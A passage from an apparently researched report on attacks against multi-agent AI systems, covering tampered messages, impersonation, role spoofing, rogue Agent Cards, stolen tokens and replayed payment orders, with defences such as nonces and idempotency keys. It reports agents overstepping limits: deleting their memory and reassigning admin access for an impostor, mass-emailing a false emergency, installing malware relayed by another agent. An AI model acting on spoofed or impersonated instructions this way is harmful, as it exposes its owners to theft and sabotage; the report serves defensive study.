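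There is less evidence on the leading commercial models. In *COPEX*, Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026) tested nine models as MCP clients, so the messages ran between an agent and its tools rather than between two agents. In 15 trials per model, altering data in transit worked once with Claude Sonnet 4.6, three times with Claude Opus 4.7, and six times each with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1. With so few trials, chance could explain much of the difference between the models. All four rates are below the lowest that He and colleagues recorded, which may reflect more careful models, a less persistent attack, or both. None of these studies repeats the agent-to-agent attack on the strongest models now available.

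Some attacks on the channel would succeed even against a more careful model. Birhan and colleagues also redirected the client's connection to a different server, which worked against all nine models because the redirection never appears in the text a model reads.

### Why no layout is always the safest

The newer tests support the finding that altered messages can steer a group, but not the original ranking of layouts. The table compares success rates for the changed-letter attack on MMLU, in per cent.

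| Experiment | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, AutoGen, biology | 93.1 | 40.7 | 43.9 | 51.5 |
| Lun and colleagues, AutoGen, science and mathematics | 20.1 | 57.9 | 83.7 | 78.2 |
| Lun and colleagues, Camel, science and mathematics | 89.8 | 1.4 | 26.6 | 3.1 |

Lun and colleagues found that the chain was the most resistant layout in their AutoGen groups but by far the most vulnerable in their Camel groups. They conclude that a designer cannot infer robustness from the layout alone, but they do not explain the reversal.

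Experiments with attackers inside the group support the same conclusion. According to the survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), the NetSafe study placed one attacker in each group and found that chains of agents were more resistant on factual and commonsense questions, but fully connected groups were more resistant on mathematics. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines an attack that works only if specific text reaches a compromised agent. Chains often blocked the attack because the text could get lost before reaching that agent. Star layouts, in which a central agent connects the others, were often vulnerable.

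The effect of altered messages depends more on what each agent can find out for itself than on the group's layout. In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) corrupted one channel at a time by replacing its messages with plausible but false information. They counted an attack as successful only if the group had solved the same task correctly without interference, a baseline missing from the 2025 experiment. One group had five agents that handled refunds, exchanges and warranty claims, and each saw only part of the case, such as the customer's records or the company's policy. In one example, a rewritten message from the database agent turned a correct refusal into an approval.

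On these customer-service tasks, corrupting a channel changed the outcome in about 35 per cent of cases in a chain and about 10 per cent in a group where every agent could message every other. When identical agents debated a question that all of them could read, the rate was at most about 7 per cent. In a debate, the other agents can weigh a false message against what they already know, whereas in the customer-service chain it may be the only account of the facts that the deciding agent receives. The percentages are rough because Li and colleagues used only 20 customer-service tasks and fairly small models.

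Li and colleagues also found that a fifth of the channels in the customer-service groups accounted for 59 per cent of the successful attacks. The most harmful channels carried messages from internal agents such as the supervisor. An attacker could corrupt these messages only by intercepting internal traffic or taking over an agent. Attacks through the customer's words or records needed much less access and succeeded in 5 to 18 per cent of cases. Of these, attacks through the records worked better, because the other agents treated reports from the database as fact and were more sceptical of the customer. Corrupting two channels succeeded in 48 per cent of cases when Li and colleagues chose the two that their method ranked as most critical, and in 35 per cent when they chose two at random.

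Accidental damage to messages has similar effects. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,882 runs in which messages were lost, delayed, truncated or corrupted. Groups with a flat layout still completed 53.0 per cent of their tasks, compared with 3.3 per cent for groups working in sequence and 3.2 per cent for hierarchies. Almost all the difference arose at the last handoff, when one agent passes its evidence to the agent that checks it or makes the decision. At earlier stages, the layouts differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. This fits the finding that the third speaker is a better target than the second. Switching to the flat layout rescued 19.3 to 27.0 per cent of failed runs, while changing the language model rescued at most 4.5 per cent.

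When part of a message was missing, 76.2 per cent of the resulting failures produced no immediate error, because what remained was still a valid message. An attacker could exploit this by deleting a condition from an approval, leaving no suspicious sentence for the receiver to notice.

The flat layout helped mainly when the deciding agent could still get the evidence by another path. Even at the end of a chain, a payments agent has such a path if it can look up order 881 in the company's own records. *When Messages Go Wrong* also found that this protection fails if the same fault affects every path. An attacker who controls a gateway or message bus carrying both the order and the lookup could alter both so that they agree.

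## How does an attacker pass as a trusted agent?

An attacker who can't intercept messages between two agents may still be able to send one in a trusted agent's name. Success depends on what the receiver accepts as proof of identity, which ranges from a name written in the message to a cryptographic key that only one agent holds.

### A name in the message

An attacker who can reach the payments agent can pass as the purchasing agent just by typing "purchasing agent" in the sender field, because nothing ties that name to the program that sent the message.

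*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a two-week red-team study by Shapira and colleagues, describes an impersonation test on the chat service Discord. A researcher changed their display name to Chris, the name of an agent's owner, and asked the agent for privileged actions. In their existing channel, the agent saw that the account's user ID did not belong to Chris and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent had no record there of the earlier conversation and inferred from the name and tone that it was talking to Chris. It deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and reassigned administrative access. Several researchers had failed to impersonate the owner before one found this route, so the case shows that the method can work but not how often.

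Asking for confirmation helps only if the question goes to someone other than the suspect. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a paper on how people authorise agents' actions, recounts two more cases from the same study. In one, two agents rightly distrusted an email, then checked with their owner by asking, over the possibly compromised Discord account, whether that account was genuine. In the other, an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset and then double-checked, but both answers came from the non-owner who had requested the reset. A payments agent makes the same mistake if it responds to a false order by asking the sender to confirm it.

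Using a familiar name can make an attacker much more successful. In a *ClawSafety* (2026) experiment, an agent read emails designed to make it disclose secrets planted in its workspace. When the workspace files named the agent's colleagues and the sender's name matched one of them, the agent leaked all 40 secrets. When the files gave only job titles, it leaked 19, although the malicious content was the same. The difference is large, but the test covered only eight cases.

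### A place in the conversation

Markers in a language model's input separate the developer's instructions, the user's messages and tool results. Developers train models to give user messages more weight than text in tool results, so an attacker who can plant text in a tool result gains by making it look like a new user message. The payments agent receives the purchasing agent's requests as user messages. Suppose it looks up order 881 in a supplier database, and the record contains text that looks like the end of the tool result followed by a new payment instruction. The payments agent may attribute that instruction to the purchasing agent.

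Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, call this role spoofing. The genuine markers are special symbols that ordinary text cannot produce, so a model could reliably use them to identify the true source. The researchers imitated the markers with ordinary characters and wrote the planted text in the style of a user. Using office tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection, they compared how often each model carried out a malicious instruction from the real user and from a disguised tool result. The table gives the rates in per cent.

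| Model | From the user | From a disguised tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8 | 47.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6 | 29.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9 | 45.2 |

The models often refused the real user too, because some of the requests were plainly malicious, so the real user's results are the baseline for the imitation's. Four of the six models obeyed the imitation almost as often as the real user, and the other two about two-thirds as often. In a second test with harmless tasks, such as forwarding an email, the imitation worked more than 95 per cent of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5 per cent). The attacker in these tests could insert any characters, so a tool that filters out imitation markers would make the attack harder.

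A malicious agent can also exploit trust built up in a conversation without impersonating another agent. In what Unit 42 calls "agent session smuggling", it uses an established A2A session to hide instructions among ordinary requests and replies. The receiving agent has correctly identified the sender, but that doesn't make each new instruction legitimate.

### A session number

A server that handles many clients often gives each one a session number, which the client repeats with every later message. The number helps the server sort its traffic, but the server can easily come to rely on it as the only proof of identity. If the payments agent does this, an attacker who learns the purchasing agent's session number can add an order to a session that the purchasing agent opened properly.

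The security company JFrog found predictable session numbers in oatpp-mcp, a component that adds MCP to programs written with the Oat++ web framework. JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) explains that the software used each session's location in memory as its session number. Computers reuse memory, so an attacker could open and close many sessions, note their numbers and wait for the server to give one of them to a legitimate client. The server would then treat the attacker's requests as the client's and send the replies to the client, so the attacker could influence what the client received but couldn't read the replies.

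JFrog demonstrated this with a client running Claude and a test server that recommended software packages. When the user asked for an image-processing package, the client displayed the package the attacker had requested and discarded the genuine answer. A developer who installed that package would run the attacker's code.

The attack could work only if the application used oatpp-mcp with one particular web transport and the attacker could reach the server. Most clients also accept a reply only if it carries an expected event number, but these numbers usually count up from a small value, so an attacker can send many replies until one matches. JFrog's advisory *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025) rates the severity as medium. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" on 20 October 2025, the day JFrog disclosed the flaw, so the entry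 cannot rule out later attacks.

JFrog recommends long random session numbers, which would make guessing impractical. They would still be bearer tokens, credentials that work for whoever holds them, so an attacker who finds the purchasing agent's number in a log file could use it to pass as that agent.

### Shared keys and individual keys

An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request. If the company gives all its agents the same key, the payments agent can tell that the sender of an order has the key, but not which agent sent it. The program that compiles the weekly spending report also has the key, so an attacker who takes over that program can put the purchasing agent's name on an order and pass the check.

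Giving each agent its own API key closes that gap, as long as the keys stay secret. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in January 2026, every agent had its own key. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers found a key to Moltbook's database in the code that the site sent to visitors' browsers. Such a key can safely be public if the database limits what its holder may see and change. Moltbook had not set those limits, so anyone could read the API keys of 1.5 million agents and use them to post or send messages as any agent on the network. Anyone could also read the agents' private messages, some of which contained credentials for other services.

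An attacker with write access to Moltbook did not need an agent's keys to impersonate it. After Moltbook had blocked access to the most sensitive tables, Wiz found that an outsider could still edit any post without logging in, and proved it by replacing one live post with a note about its test. Readers, human or agent, would have seen the altered text under the original author's name. Moltbook fixed the last known gap at 01:00 UTC on 1 February 2026, about three hours after Wiz first made contact. Fortune (2026) reported the findings the next day. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same fault independently.

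Wiz does not report that any attacker used this access, but it says the exposure raises questions about the integrity of everything on the site during that period. In a milder form of impersonation, people could post as agents with a simple web request, without exploiting any flaw, because Moltbook could not check whether an "agent" was an AI. The 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people.

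A private key is stronger evidence because the purchasing agent never sends it. The purchasing agent uses it to sign an order or to prove its identity when it connects, and the payments agent checks the result with the matching public key. An attacker would gain nothing by reading the payments agent's database, since public keys are not secret. The attacker would have to steal the private key, get the purchasing agent to sign a false order, or convince the payments agent that the attacker's public key belongs to the purchasing agent. Whether the last method works depends on how agents learn each other's addresses and keys.

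### False entries in a directory

So far, the purchasing agent has known where to find the payments agent. Suppose instead that it searches a registry for any agent that can pay suppliers and gets back Agent Cards. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* compares an Agent Card to a business card, which anyone can print, and asks what stops a malicious program from publishing an Agent Card that reads "I am the Payment Processor".

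An attacker who publishes such a card puts their own address on it. The purchasing agent automatically connects to that address and hands over the order, perhaps with a credential. The attacker can change the order, forward it to the real payments agent and pass the confirmation back. The attacker now sits between the two agents without controlling a router, a message bus or a gateway. TLS doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can get a valid certificate for a domain they own. The certificate shows that the purchasing agent reached the address on the card, but not that the card describes its owner truthfully. A person who glances at the card may also miss the deception if the name differs from the genuine one by a single character.

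A2A has supported signatures on Agent Cards since version 0.3 but does not enforce them, according to Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol*. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* gives the example of a travel-planning system in which a false hotel agent diverts payment requests to a phishing address. It also cites spoofing success rates of up to 70 per cent in peer-to-peer discovery, but that is the highest figure from other researchers' scenarios and a poor guide to the risk in a typical deployment.

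Even a correctly addressed card can mislead a language model that is choosing among agents. LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* describes a 2025 demonstration by SpiderLabs, the research team of Trustwave, a security company that is now part of LevelBlue. A consultant set up four dummy agents on one machine. One repeated text, one reported the weather and one converted currencies. The fourth was a rogue agent whose card stated that it did everything well and should always be chosen. The consultant then asked a host agent to convert one British pound into US dollars.

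According to its published reasoning, the host agent recognised the currency converter as the relevant specialist but chose the rogue agent anyway, citing the rogue agent's general ability and priority. An attacker in that position would receive the user's data and could return a slightly wrong exchange rate. The consultant proposed calling this "agent-in-the-middle", a name He and colleagues use for a different attack.

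The demonstration is a proof of concept. The post reports a single question, the agents' answers were fixed in advance, and no attacker was involved. The demonstration also assumes that the attacker has taken over an agent on the host's list or added one to it. A company that lists its agents by hand would be harder to attack than one that accepts cards from an open registry.

A card may also contain instructions unrelated to choosing an agent. *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026), from the test-equipment maker Keysight, demonstrates an attack in which a remote agent hides commands in its card. The commands take effect when the host agent's software copies the card into the model's input without marking it as data. The attack can therefore harm the host before it has delegated anything.

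### Why the model is a poor check

Even a capable model usually has little information with which to detect an impostor. The software around it has access to the certificate, account ID and network address of each connection, but the model receives only what that software copies into its input. In the Discord case, the agent could have used the user ID to detect the false owner in either channel, but only if it had the real owner's ID and compared it with the sender's.

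Models also misread the evidence they do have, which Edelman and colleagues argue is a side effect of training. In ordinary conversations, text that reads like a user's message nearly always comes from the user, so a model can do well in training by relying on style, or on anything that looks like a marker, without learning to prefer the one dependable cue. In the researchers' small artificial model of the training process, teaching a model to ignore misleading style made it more vulnerable to imitation markers. They then trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to resist style-based attacks and found that it remained vulnerable to marker-based ones. Further training against known attacks may therefore improve a model's test scores while leaving it vulnerable to other attacks.

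### Do models obey other agents more readily than people?

The best-known result comes from *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025). They tried to make 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, install malware on a test machine. A direct request from the user worked against 17 of them, and a hidden instruction in a document worked against 15. The attack worked against all 18 when one agent read the poisoned document and passed the instruction to a second agent that could run commands. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

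These percentages are shares of the models tested. The researchers wrote six versions of the malicious request, ran each up to three times, and counted a model as vulnerable if it installed the malware at least once. The difference between the user and the fellow agent comes from one model, Llama 4, which refused the user and obeyed the agent. The difference between the fellow agent and the document is firmer, because one version of the request succeeded against every model when a fellow agent passed it on, whereas the most effective version in a document succeeded against 77.8 per cent.

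The second agent may have complied for reasons other than trust in other agents. Its designers had given it the sole job of carrying out the instructions it received. It also received the bare command, while the user's request came with odd spelling or urgent demands that might have made a model more likely to refuse. A further test with three of the models is evidence against the trust explanation. When the agents could only test a network connection, attacks through the user and the document still worked, but the fellow agent's request failed against all three. The second agent picked out the network address it needed and ignored the rest. With a more flexible tool, the request succeeded again. The results show that an agent built to run whatever another agent sends will usually run malware too, which is enough reason to avoid that design.

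Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, came closer to isolating the effect of trust. A planning agent turned harmful requests into steps for a second agent to carry out. The second agent received the steps either as an ordinary user message or with a standing instruction that the planner had validated and approved the task. The researchers ran three trials of each of 30 scenarios. The table shows how often the second agent complied, in per cent.

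| Second agent's model | Ordinary user message | Presented as approved by the planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.6 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 41.1 | 56.7 |

The claim of approval made two models more compliant and one much less compliant, and hardly affected the fourth. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. When the same model played both planner and second agent, the claim raised compliance by about 18 to 23 points for GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, and these increases remained significant after correction. Claude again became less compliant. These results do not fit a general rule that models trust other agents more than they trust people.

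In a separate test, one sentence in the standing instructions affected how often models complied with disguised harmful tasks. GPT complied with 60.0 per cent of the tasks when told that the planner had validated them, but with 13.3 per cent when told to evaluate them independently. For DeepSeek, the rate fell from 60.0 to 23.3 per cent. Wording the request as routine business worked more reliably than claiming approval. In a larger set of 114 scenarios, it raised compliance by 16 to 24 percentage points for three of the four model families and left Claude's unchanged. An attacker may therefore gain more by presenting a theft as the payment of a supplier's invoice than by claiming that the planner approved it.

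The absolute rates are uncertain because a language model judged the answers, and two other judging models counted considerably fewer of them as compliant. The agents had no tools, so Liu and colleagues measured their willingness to act, not completed attacks. All four models tested were small.

An agent's rank and labels also affect how other agents respond to it, and an impostor can choose whichever rank suits the attack. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), agents complied with unsafe requests more often when the requester had higher status than they did than when it had lower status.

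In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied labels on a larger scale, with 1,890 tasks and 16 agent systems. An orchestrating agent divided each task among four subagents, one of which had a risky goal. The orchestrator saw a label for each subagent showing, for example, whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. Swapping the family labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response. In the paper's printed examples, the set of models changes along with the label, so the label may not explain the whole increase.

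The orchestrator acted on the risky response even when another subagent contradicted it in 72.0 per cent of cases on average, with a range of 48.0 to 100 per cent between systems. This situation was uncommon. The researchers list 760 runs, out of 27,826 valid ones, in which the risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. Of the three defences they tried, hiding the labels helped most consistently. That works for labels that only suggest competence, but the payments agent needs to know who sent an order, so its software has to check the sender before the model reads the message.

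### Looking for the misdirected clusters

Almost all of this evidence comes from researchers rather than attackers. OWASP's launch post names an example for six of the other nine risks on its list, but none for its claim about misdirected clusters of agents.

None of the documented cases fills the gap. The creator of Trustwave's rogue agent also set the task it won. JFrog disclosed the session flaw seven weeks before the list came out, and no exploitation was known at the time. The Moltbook exposure came to light almost eight weeks after the list, and the only altered post Wiz describes is its own.

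The nearest match is another test in *Agents of Chaos*, also too late to be the source. A researcher posing as the agent's owner reported a made-up emergency and told the agent to spread the news. The agent emailed everyone on its mailing list and beyond, and tried to publish the story on Moltbook, but a temporary suspension there prevented the post. A single impersonation had led the agent to message a whole group, but the only recipients known to have reacted were people taking part in the research, several of whom asked about the message within minutes.

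A company that suffered such an attack might not disclose it or recognise it. An order sent with a stolen key carries a valid credential, so the company would discover the forgery only if someone compared the two agents' logs.

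## How can a genuine old message be used as an attack?

An attacker can replay the €12,000 payment order even if the purchasing agent signs it. The attack takes five steps.

1. The purchasing agent writes "pay supplier 4471 €12,000 for order 881", signs it with its private key and sends it.
2. The attacker copies the order and its signature, for instance from an open message bus, a gateway or a log file.
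3. The payments agent checks the signature with the purchasing agent's public key, finds it valid and pays.
4. The next day, the attacker sends the copy to the payments agent.
5. The payments agent runs the same check on the same text with the same key, gets the same result and pays again.

The signature proves that the purchasing agent once wrote the message, but not how many times the message has arrived. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for agents that pass a task from one to the next, and notes that cryptographic checks alone cannot detect a replay. The receiver also has to remember which messages it has accepted, or ask the sender for something new.

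TLS stops an attacker on the network path from replaying data within a connection. It numbers the pieces of data, so a repeated piece only causes an error. An optional feature of TLS 1.3, called early data, weakens this protection for the first data a client sends. The protection does not extend across connections, so a gateway that has decrypted the order can send it again over a new connection, and so can anyone who finds it in a log and can reach the payments agent.

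### Old messages, old tokens and old permissions

"Replay" can also mean the reuse of a stolen token, and acting on a withdrawn permission can cause similar harm. These two problems and the replay of old messages need different defences.

| What the attacker uses | What the attacker can do | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of a signed order | Have the same order carried out again | The receiver recognises repeated messages |
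| A stolen bearer token | Send new orders until the token expires | The token works only with its owner's key |
| A withdrawn delegation | Keep acting wherever the withdrawal has not taken effect | The service checks the permission when it acts |

Attackers regularly reuse stolen tokens against ordinary user accounts. Trent's *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (2026) summarises the security company Huntress's findings on a campaign that ran from July to September 2026. The attackers captured the session tokens that people receive after logging in, and used them to enter 97 Microsoft 365 accounts at 79 organisations. Multi-factor login didn't help because the account owners had already completed it. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) reports that data stolen by malware also contains reusable session tokens and API keys for AI services. Neither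 report describes a replayed message between agents, and the evidence on that comes from protocol analysis and laboratory tests.

### How long must the receiver remember a message?

The simplest defence is a timestamp inside the signed part of the order. The payments agent refuses any order whose timestamp is too far from its own clock, which stops the copy sent the next day but not one sent ten seconds later. The permitted difference can't be too small, because messages take time to arrive and clocks rarely agree exactly. If the limit is two minutes and the purchasing agent's clock runs three minutes slow, the payments agent will refuse every genuine order. An attacker who can set the payments agent's clock back can also make old orders acceptable again.

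A nonce prevents an attacker from replaying a message while its timestamp is still valid. The purchasing agent puts a new random value in the signed part of each order, and the payments agent keeps a list of the values it has accepted and refuses any order that repeats one. Timestamps keep this list from growing forever, because the payments agent can delete a nonce once its message is too old to pass the time check.

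Suppose the payments agent accepts timestamps up to 120 seconds either side of its own clock. It may then have to store a nonce for as long as 240 seconds. For example, an order from a machine whose clock is 120 seconds fast could arrive at 12:00:00 with the timestamp 12:02:00, and it would stay acceptable until 12:04:00. If the agent deleted the nonce after 120 seconds, a copy sent at 12:03:00 would pass both checks.

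At 50 messages a second, the list holds 50 × 240 = 12,000 nonces. At 16 bytes each, they take up 192 kB. A real list needs more space because it also stores expiry times, but memory is not much of a problem at this scale.

A longer time limit makes the list longer. In the protocol designed by Laws and colleagues, the user sets a deadline for each task, and each agent keeps a record of the task's number and the step it has accepted until the deadline passes. With a 24-hour deadline and the same traffic, the list would hold 4.32 million entries, or about 69 MB at 16 bytes each.

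An attacker could try to exhaust the payments agent's memory by sending many messages with new nonces. The agent can keep strangers off its list of nonces by checking each signature before storing the nonce, but a sender with a valid key could still fill the list. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a proposed protocol for verifiable messages between agents, limits the list to 4,096 nonces per sender by default. When the list is full, the receiver drops the oldest arrival and then refuses any message from that sender with a timestamp equal to or earlier than the dropped message's. This blocks replays, but also some genuine messages. At 50 messages a second, a sender would fill the list in about 82 seconds, and the receiver would then refuse genuine messages delayed longer than that.

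Some designs leave out nonces. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) relies instead on time limits and on spotting suspicious patterns in an agent's requests. That may catch a long series of repeats, but even one extra payment of €12,000 is a loss.

### Restarts and multiple copies

Suppose the payments agent keeps its list only in working memory. It pays order 881, stamped 12:00:00, crashes at 12:00:20 and restarts ten seconds later with an empty list. A copy of the order will then pass both checks until 12:02:00. An attacker who knows how to crash the agent can choose when this happens.

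In Ghosh's protocol, a restarted receiver refuses every message signed before it created its new list, and honest senders have to ask again. That would stop the copy of order 881. The proof assumes that no message has a timestamp later than the receiver's clock when it first arrives. An order from the machine with the fast clock would break that assumption, because its timestamp could be later than the restart. With a 120-second allowance, the payments agent would have to refuse everything stamped before 12:02:30, so it would make no payments for about two minutes. Saving the list to disk avoids the interruption, as long as the agent writes each nonce before it pays.

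Companies often run several copies of a busy service. If each copy of the payments agent keeps its own list, an attacker can resend the order until it reaches a copy that hasn't seen it. According to *RFC 9449*, an internet standard for tokens tied to their owner's key, a strict single-use check may not be feasible when several servers share no state. Ghosh's software keeps a separate list in each process, so the operator must route all of a sender's messages to the same process.

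A shared list solves the problem if the copies check for a nonce and add it in a single step. Otherwise, two copies that look up the same nonce at the same moment can both find it missing, and both will pay. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, prevents this with an indivisible operation that adds the nonce only if it is absent.

Ghosh tested 50 replays of several kinds. A plain A2A receiver made no checks and accepted all 50. A receiver with signed web requests, a 300-second time limit and a list of nonces caught 30. It missed ten that followed a restart and ten with timestamps older than the cut-off that Ghosh's protocol keeps for each sender. Ghosh's protocol caught all 50, but he designed both the protocol and the test. He also modelled the other receivers from their specifications instead of running real products, so the result is better evidence of which checks matter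 than of how any product performs.

The signed part of an order should also name its receiver. Otherwise, an attacker could send a copy of the order to another payments agent that has never seen its nonce.

### Counters and challenges

A counter needs much less memory. The purchasing agent numbers its messages, and the payments agent stores only the highest number it has accepted. But if message 58 arrives before message 57, a receiver that accepts only rising numbers will refuse 57, and a supplier goes unpaid. A receiver that requires every number in turn will stop at the first lost message. As a compromise, some network protocols accept slightly late messages and record which of their numbers have arrived, which amounts to keeping a short list of nonces.

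The sender also has to store the last number it used. If the purchasing agent restarts its count from 1, the payments agent will refuse its messages until the count passes the old maximum. Counters therefore suit a single ordered connection, such as a TLS session, better than a message bus with many senders and readers.

Challenge and response avoids both clock errors and long lists. The payments agent sends a new random value, and the purchasing agent signs that value together with the order. An old copy fails because it contains an old challenge. Each order requires an extra round trip, however. This works poorly on a message bus, where the purchasing agent publishes an order without waiting for a reply and may no longer be running when the challenge arrives.

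### Tokens that work only for their owner

None of these checks stops a thief who has the purchasing agent's bearer token and writes a new order with a new nonce, but a sender-constrained token can. DPoP, defined in RFC 9449, ties the token to a key pair. With each request, the agent sends a short proof, signed with its private key, that gives the web address, request type, time and a unique identifier. A thief who has only the token can't produce the proof.

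A thief who captures both the token and a proof can use them at the same address until the proof expires, unless the server remembers the proof's identifier. The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so the thief could attach a different payment order to it. The standard relies on TLS to protect the body, but TLS doesn't protect it from a gateway that decrypts the traffic. Someone who controls the agent's machine can also sign proofs with future dates and use them later on another machine. The RFC Editor's document gives the example of a bank employee who does this to avoid the bank's audit controls. The server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that the server recently issued. If that value encodes the server's time, the server doesn't have to rely on the client's clock.

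In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) tested stolen tokens in a multi-agent setting. Their default runtime, the software in which the agents operate, gave the first agent one broad bearer token, which that agent passed unchanged to its subagents and tools. An attacker who stole the token could use it from elsewhere. The researchers then placed a broker between the agents and their tools. Whenever one agent delegated a task to another, the broker issued a new short-lived token, limited to that task and tied to the receiving agent's machine identity. The stolen token no longer worked, and the broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens they generated.

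The experiment was small, with a broker of about 160 lines of Python and no live language model. The researchers have not released the code, and they work for a company that sells a related product. The default runtime was their own model of common practice and had no defence against token theft, so its failure was predictable. A more informative test of the broker's limits showed that a stolen token still worked when the attacker could present the victim's machine identity. The protection is therefore only as strong as the system that issues and checks those identities.

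The broker checks each token's signature, owner and permitted actions, and whether it has been revoked. As described, these checks don't limit how often the rightful owner may repeat a permitted action. A company would still need a nonce or other record to stop a second copy of the €12,000 order.

### Permissions that outlast their withdrawal

Suppose that at noon a manager withdraws the purchasing agent's authority to order payments. An attacker who controls that agent can keep ordering payments from any system that hasn't received notice of the withdrawal, and an attacker on the network can delay that notice even if it is encrypted.

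Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, measured this gap with eight gateways that controlled access to files and a database. Two servers received notices of withdrawal, and each had to pass them on to four gateways. The researchers let both servers confirm and store a notice, but blocked one from passing it on. All 112 calls through that server's four gateways still took effect, out of 225 calls in total. A sender could therefore have confirmation from every server while half the gateways still accepted the old permission. No calls took effect when both servers could pass on the notice, or after the researchers removed the block. The 49.78 per cent rate reflects how they divided the calls between gateways and is not an estimate of the risk elsewhere.

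In a further test, a live agent chose its own actions after the withdrawal. It made 145 changes to files and data when one server was blocked, but the gateways refused all 31 of its later calls when delivery was normal.

Work already under way can also continue after authority is withdrawn. An order the purchasing agent published at 11:59 may still be waiting on the bus at noon. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain that withdrawing one token may leave derived tokens, queued messages and half-completed operations able to act. Cancelling the task in MCP or A2A is only a request to stop and doesn't prove that the work has stopped. In their tests, a scheduled action still took effect in two runs that only cancelled the task and one that only withdrew the authority. It failed in both runs that also made the service carrying out the action refuse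 anything based on the old authority.

The company's payments agent should therefore check the purchasing agent's authority just before it pays, not only when the order arrives. If it can't, permissions that expire quickly limit the damage. Ghosh's protocol has no way to withdraw a permission early, so each one expires within 24 hours.

### When an agent repeats itself

Replay defences check for a second copy of the same message. When conventional software receives no answer, it usually sends the same request again, and a programmer can make it keep the same identifier. An agent may instead reconsider the task and write a new request, such as "please settle the €12,000 we owe supplier 4471 for order 881". This message has a new timestamp, nonce and signature, so it passes every freshness check even though it requests the same payment again.

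In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this semantic replay and measure how often it happens. They gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and changes to credentials, and left the agents uncertain about the outcome in one of four ways. They ran every combination three times, for 10,152 runs in total. In 39.8 per cent of runs, the agent proposed an equivalent action a second time. The rate was 58.0 per cent after a lost acknowledgement, 46.0 after a timeout, 31.0 after an ambiguous result, and 24.0 after a delegation or restart. The three model families had similar overall rates, from 36 to 44 per cent.

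Single-use tokens didn't stop the repeated proposals. The token system rejected used tokens, but it issued a new one for each of the 4,036 repeats.

CapLease, a research system, prevents duplicate payments by keeping a durable record of each approved action. The record combines the user, the operation, its full details and its target with the confirmation in which the user approved it. If the agent proposes the same payment again under that confirmation, the system finds the existing record and grants no new permission. Before it contacts the bank, it marks the payment as in progress and derives an idempotency key from the record, which the bank uses to recognize repeated requests for the same payment. Unlike a nonce, which must change with every message, this key must stay the same when the system tries again. If the bank's reply gets lost, the system resends the request with the same key,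 and the bank returns the first result instead of paying twice.

CapLease prevented actions from taking effect twice in all the tests where the final service recognised the key, including 12,000 in which the researchers killed and restarted processes. An ordinary ledger on a server did equally well when it stored the same information. Xu and colleagues conclude that the stored record provides the protection and that the form of the token matters little.

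The method depends on two things outside the record. The final service must honour the idempotency key, and duplicates reappeared when the researchers used a service that did not. The system must also recognise the same action in different forms. In a test with 324 pairs of equivalent requests, adding rules for each tool cut the share of pairs the system missed from 13.9 to 0.9 per cent. The rules did not wrongly match any of a separate 324 pairs with different effects. Two genuine instalments of €12,000 could look identical, but the user's separate confirmations would distinguish them.

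### How many repeated proposals become repeated payments?

The 39.8 per cent figure counts proposals, and a careful agent may check what happened before it acts again. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built this check into the software around the agent, which allows a retry only if the first action has not taken effect. Duplicates fell, but the test covered only two simulated tasks and one model.

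*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) offers much broader evidence, from 25,930 runs with nine recent models in simulated services that included billing and email. Li counted actions that actually happened twice. When only the acknowledgement was lost, the strongest models almost always checked before retrying. When told to do everything exactly once, they duplicated the action in 0.5 per cent of runs, compared with 18 per cent for weaker models.

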